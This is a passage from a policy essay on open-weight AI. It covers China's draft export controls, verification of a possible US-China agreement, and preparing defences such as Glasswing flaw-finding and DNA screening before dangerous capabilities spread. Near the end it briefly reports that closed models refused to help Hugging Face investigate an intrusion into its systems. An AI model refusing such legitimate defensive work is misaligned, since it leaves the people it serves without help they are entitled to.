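China's government tightly controls information at home, and Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that it could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. He infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

The Chinese government has several reasons to welcome open-weight releases. Foreign developers improve Chinese models at no cost to China, which partly makes up for its shortage of chips. A Chinese bank, ministry or army unit with its own copy of a model can run it offline on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut it off. In *Two Loops* (2026), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a feedback loop in which low prices and open weights bring in users, and their use leads to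 improvements that attract more users.

Open weights also bring diplomatic influence. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that promises to help developing countries get access to AI. Cheung and Wang quote the law professor Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to also accept the technical standards and norms that come with them. Lawfare compares this to China's earlier telecoms projects in Africa, where subsidised equipment left countries dependent on Chinese suppliers. Weights create less dependence, since a country can keep using its copy of a model or replace it more easily than a telephone network.

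The Chinese government also worries about control. In his July speech, Xi called for openness but also asked for AI to be secure and controllable, and for better measures against losing control of it. Just over a week earlier, Reuters had reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring the models' public release, according to CNAS (2026).

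Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to pass identity checks and surveillance, with or without an AI model. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China with them and the United States already has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for rival states but less reassuring about criminals, since a well-funded gang could run even Kimi K3 on one rented server.

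Chinese academics have suggested rules for which AI technology can be released openly. At a Supreme People's Court round table in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of restriction. Developers would only have to register basic open-source technology, frontier technology would face a security assessment and export controls, and technology vital to national security would normally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose published parameters could be used to find system vulnerabilities. Under a strict reading, Huang's list would have covered GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained to find flaws in software.

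### The draft controls of October 2026

On 16 October, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The prohibited technologies include models trained on data the state classes as core, and software that uses AI to generate malicious code.

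A large model would fall into the restricted group if it used at least 10^26 training operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, calculates that Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter limit. DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but would still be restricted because it ranks in the top ten.

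What happens to a restricted model depends on how it leaves China:

| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, website or programming interface | Not covered |
| Leaves weights online that are already public | Not covered |
| Publishes new weights | Simplified, largely automatic licence |
| Sells the technology to a foreign company, or installs an unpublished model abroad | Ordinary export licence |

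The exemption for public technology resembles the American one. Under the simplified licence for new releases, companies could in most cases export as soon as they had filed the paperwork, according to 上游新闻's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account run by the state broadcaster CCTV. The commentary adds that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered under the temporary rules and then released technology openly.

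Analysts disagree about how much the draft changes. CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, took it as a sign that Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models may be shifting. According to China Money Network, Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics told The National that an export control is not usually an export ban. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, was more concerned about the trade truce and warned that Washington might retaliate. 荣 connects the draft to Manus, an AI start-up that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before Beijing blocked the deal. On that reading, the draft mainly targets the sale of Chinese technology to foreign companies.

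Events since October support the milder readings. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro while the registration requirement was in force. But through registration, the ministry learns in advance who intends to publish what. If officials later decided to stop a release, they could refuse an automatic licence or replace it with an ordinary one, without building a new system.

The public consultation closed on 15 November. TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) reports that the ministry announced at the start of December that certain legged robots and their software will need export licences from 29 December. The AI list was apparently still a draft then, so the temporary registration rules continued to apply.

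A Chinese halt would reduce the supply of open weights much more than an American one. With releases from only American and European developers, the best open model would have been Ergo, which by Raschka's measurements lagged the closed frontier by almost four months more than K3.1 Pro did. If American developers alone had stopped, the best open model would still have been K3.1 Pro. The extra time from a Chinese halt would help people who repair software, though developers in other countries might work faster to fill the gap.

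### How far the nuclear comparison goes

People who think international restraint is possible often point to nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do, and nearly every other country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty depends on the difficulty of making bomb material. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large, unusual plants that inspectors can visit. Designs alone are not enough. Libya bought centrifuge technology from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan but still had no bomb when it gave up its programme in 2003. By contrast, a file of model weights is the finished product, and one person could distribute it to millions of people in an afternoon.

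An episode from 1979 more closely resembles the problem of open weights. The US government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Six months later a newspaper in Wisconsin published a letter containing similar information, which made restraint by other publishers pointless, and the government dropped the case. The consequences were limited because readers still lacked the plutonium needed to build a bomb.

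The nuclear comparison works best for chips, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, the factories cost tens of billions of dollars, and large data centres are hard to hide. Governments could track who has these chips, somewhat as they track enriched uranium. This would help control who trains and runs the largest models, but not who holds a copy of the weights.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Countries that now rely on free Chinese models would probably expect a similar bargain, such as guaranteed access to hosted models that no single government could cut off.

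### What an agreement would have to verify

The United States and China have agreed that humans should control decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. The channel could help after a dangerous release, but it doesn't commit either country to preventing one.

Suppose the two governments agreed that nobody in either country would publish a model above some level of hacking or biological ability. The most obvious breach would be easy to detect, because published weights are public. It would also be impossible to reverse. Verification would therefore have to work before publication, and cover at least four things:

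- **Capability:** both sides would need to trust the same tests, run on a version of the model without its refusals and with serious attempts to improve it.
- **Training:** each side would need to know which large models the other was building, perhaps from records of chips and inspections of data centres.
- **Security:** each developer would have to protect its weights well enough that a thief or a disloyal employee couldn't publish them.
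- **Origin:** if weights appeared anonymously, investigators would need to find out whose they were.

Monitoring chips would be the easiest part, but it would miss a lot. GLM-5.3 became far better at hacking through further training on the same base as GLM-5.2, so an inspector who only counted large new training runs would have had no warning. Inspectors would also need to test finished models and retest them after any further training.

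Each government would be reluctant to give the other's inspectors access to its best weights. They could run agreed tests on sealed machines that output only the scores, but the builders of those machines would have to convince both sides that the hardware neither leaks weights nor falsifies results. The test questions would also be sensitive, because a good test of biological weapons knowledge is partly a guide to making the weapons. To help trace anonymous leaks, each developer could deposit a hash of its weights with a neutral body. A hash matches only an exact copy, so identifying a modified copy would require a statistical comparison with the original.

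The two governments would also have to bring in others. Mistral is French, and researchers and money can move to countries outside an agreement. If even one capable outsider published its models, the agreement would delay the spread only until that outsider caught up. China would also want something in return for giving up the influence that open models bring. The obvious offer is looser chip controls, but these would help Chinese developers reach the agreed limit sooner.

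As a more modest first step, each government could give the other 30 days' notice before one of its developers publishes a model above an agreed level, and share the test results. China's registration rules already give its commerce ministry some of this information. The US government would have less to share as long as its own review leaves out open-weight models.

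## Preparing for capabilities that will spread

If governments can delay the spread of a dangerous capability but not prevent it, they can use the delay to make the capability less dangerous. This is the main alternative to the argument for restriction. Its supporters mostly agree that AI could help people carry out terrible attacks, but they don't think governments can keep the necessary models away from attackers forever.

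### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argues that permanent non-proliferation would be both ineffective and a threat to freedom. Training the best model of the day costs more every year, but matching any fixed level of ability costs less. Rules about the frontier can therefore concentrate on a few companies with enormous data centres, while a rule about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people every year and would eventually have to cover ordinary computers.

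Toner also criticises supporters of open models who end the argument there, because the danger remains. She proposes making the most of what she calls the adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI. It begins when experts can clearly forecast a capability and ends when the capability is widely available. Toner supports both better forecasts, which make the buffer start earlier, and limited restrictions, which make it end later.

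Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already made a similar proposal. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability without changing who has it, and resilience as a society's capacity to adapt. They distinguish three kinds of measure, which apply to attacks on software and to biological attacks:

| Kind of measure | Aim | Software | Biology |
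|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make a harmful use harder or less attractive | Tracing and prosecuting attackers | Screening DNA orders |
| Defence | Stop the attempt from doing its first damage | Fixing flaws | Cleaner indoor air |
| Remedy | Limit the damage that follows | Backup power for hospitals | Vaccines and treatments |

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the strongest recent statement of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, call resilience "the most neglected component today" and want it to become central to managing AI risks. Kapoor and Narayanan give their reasons in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argue that non-proliferation depends on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat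 it. Resilience, in their account, consists of many separate defences, which also help against attacks that don't involve AI.

They point out that fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until it fails, have for years been better than people at finding certain flaws. Anyone could download them, and they became standard tools for defenders. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because a fuzzer can't plan and carry out an attack on a company's network, which Kimi K3.1 Pro did in AISI's tests.

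### When preparation succeeds

Preparation succeeds if the defence is in place before an open model reaches the capability:

date preparation starts + time needed < date an open model reaches the capability

If defenders start on the day a closed model first reaches the capability, the time they need must be shorter than the lag. With a lag of five months, a defence that takes four months will be ready in time. A reliable forecast two months before the closed model appears would give defenders seven months. If they got access to the closed model six weeks late, they would have about three and a half months.

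A defence is in place when it protects the people attackers might target. A patch nobody has installed doesn't count, nor does a vaccine that exists only in a laboratory.

### Early access to find software flaws

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). About 50 organisations had joined by late May, and most had found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

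Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for security flaws. Security experts checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Anthropic says a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out the flaws still waiting for a patch, so the typical wait was probably longer.

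In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the small number of patches strange and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic withheld them because details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't fully judge the programme until the patches are out.

The backlog was still large in November. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted 37,966 possible flaws and 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Its count of fixes is too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 flaws for which maintainers had published a fix, whether or not they had answered Anthropic's report. Even so, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. Many of those reports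 were recent, because Anthropic's public list had more than doubled in eight weeks. The figures also leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft found and fixed in their own products.

The main shortage is people. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws. The maintainers who receive the reports are often unpaid. In *Newsletter #017*, Gascón (2026) reports that the volunteers who handle security reports for many JavaScript projects stopped work for almost three weeks from 17 September. They still published a record 34 flaws that month.

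Organisations that pay people to fix their own code do so much faster. Companies used an Anthropic tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports on a similar effort inside Anthropic. This suggests that paying open-source maintainers would shorten the preparation time more than a better model for finding flaws would.

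### How long patches take to reach users

Firefox normally updates itself, so most of its users probably got Mozilla's fixes within weeks. Organisations that have to test and install patches themselves take longer. In its 2024 report on data breaches, Verizon found that organisations needed about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. About 8% were still open after a year. Other flaws probably stay open longer, because organisations have less reason to fix them.

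Glasswing's first partners had a 143-day head start before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Suppose a partner found a flaw on day 30 and the maintainer published a patch two weeks later. At the speed Verizon measured, half of the affected systems would have the patch by about day 99. The head start would protect most users of well-maintained software, but a large minority of systems would still be vulnerable on day 143, and 8% would remain so on day 409.

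Publishing a patch also increases the risk to people who don't install it, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks, which leaves less time to update. Sometimes users have nothing to install because maintainers have fixed a flaw in a project's main code but not in the released version. Bressers (2026) discusses these gaps in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* and says they have become very easy to find.

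Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the usual 90-day wait before publishing a flaw's details to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in 2027. Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that AI has made others more likely to find the same flaw. VulnCheck's count of duplicates on Anthropic's list supports this, rising from 2 to 1,670 between early September and early November. A shorter deadline pressures companies that have been slow to fix flaws, but it is risky for volunteers who already have more reports than they can read.

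### Screening DNA orders

Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy pieces of DNA from a company that makes them to order. The company can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins and, if it finds a match, check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering that DNA. This screening works no matter which AI model helped the customer, if any did. Members of an industry association that promises to screen orders say they account for about 80% of the world's capacity to make DNA to order.

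An attacker can look for a supplier in the other 20%, or try to deceive a company that does screen. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Small machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory are another gap. AI can also redesign a toxin so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. Microsoft researchers found in 2023 that such designs got past screening software. They worked privately with suppliers on a fix before publishing their results in 2025. The improved software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

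The law has changed more slowly than the software. President Biden's order on AI in October 2023 led to federal rules on screening DNA orders, which were due to apply from April 2025. They covered only buyers who used federal research money, so a private customer could still go to a company that didn't screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. At the beginning of 2026, no federal law required DNA companies to screen their orders. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced soon afterwards would require them to, and the European Commission had proposed a similar requirement in December 2025.

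Companies could probably adopt better screening within months, well within a typical lag, but governments had already spent more than two years on the rules. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute such delays to resilience needing legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict an AI company with a single order.

### Vaccines and indoor air

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later. This unusually fast development depended on years of earlier research into related viruses. Vaccinating half of the world's population took about another year. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut the time from a new virus to a usable vaccine to 100 days.

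Because nobody can make a vaccine for a virus that doesn't exist yet, the means to respond must be ready before the capability spreads. These include factories, trial networks and vaccine designs that scientists can adapt quickly, and they take years and steady funding to build. mRNA vaccines were the fastest kind to develop against COVID-19, but in August 2025 the US health department began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

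Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light can reduce the spread of almost any airborne disease, so they help even if nobody knows which one to expect. But they would have to be installed in millions of buildings. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that about 36,000 American schools needed new or improved heating, ventilation and cooling systems. A country that upgraded 10% of its buildings a year would need five years to reach half of them, twelve times as long as a five-month lag. Providing portable air filters and stockpiling good masks is quicker.

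Work on the most useful biological defences therefore has to start before a closed model demonstrates the danger. In 2025, Toner thought the adaptation buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to do this.

### Where preparation falls short

Some systems will never get a patch. The manufacturer may have gone out of business, or a factory may be unable to stop a machine long enough to update it. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, two months after Microsoft published a patch that would have stopped it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

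Owners of such systems can disconnect them from the internet, require a second proof of identity at login and keep backups. These measures help against flaws that nobody has found yet. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, reports that Anthropic has chosen 11 firms for a programme to help defend industrial equipment. The programme began in October, after GLM-5.3's weights became public.

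For other threats, attack may stay easier than defence however long people prepare. To stop a biological attacker, a government has to persuade or compel every supplier to check, because the attacker needs only one that doesn't. With fake sexual images, society can only limit the damage. A 2025 American law, for example, gives online platforms 48 hours to remove such images after a victim asks. Where defence can't catch up, the adaptation buffer is less useful and the case for restriction is stronger.

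The buffer could also shrink. If the lag fell from five months to two, the patch in the example above would reach fewer than half of the affected systems in time. Frequent advances are a problem even if the lag stays the same. If a new dangerous capability appears every four months and each takes eight months to prepare for, defenders are always preparing for two at once, probably with the same staff. Toner acknowledges that preparation may fail if several threats arrive together, or if a new technique suddenly makes already-public models much better at hacking, and she doesn't offer it as an answer to AI takeover.

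### When restriction helps preparation

A temporary restriction is most useful when a defence is nearly ready. If maintainers need six months and the lag is five, a one-month delay gives them enough time to finish. The same delay only postpones the harm if nobody is working on the defence. A government that delays a release should therefore say which defence it is waiting for and who is paying for it. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose strict non-proliferation but accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. Toner suspects that many advocates of non-proliferation really want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position.

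Early access for defenders combines the two approaches, since Anthropic could give Glasswing's partners a head start only by withholding the model from everyone else. But this favours the organisations that the developer selects. A small hospital is unlikely to be one of them, so it depends on its suppliers to pass on the benefits.

Restriction and preparation compete when a restriction takes tools away from defenders, as when closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate an intrusion into its systems. They can also compete for money and political attention. A ban mostly burdens AI companies, while preparation burdens taxpayers, hospitals and volunteers, so a government may prefer the ban even if preparation would save more lives. A ban that appears to have solved the problem also makes it harder to argue for spending on air filters.

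How long a restriction should last depends on the threat. For software flaws, a few months can be enough to protect most well-maintained systems, and the benefit of waiting longer soon declines. For biological weapons, the most valuable defences take years to build, so a few months is too short unless the work began long before. A government that hasn't started that work has a stronger reason to restrict biological capabilities, and would need to do so for longer.
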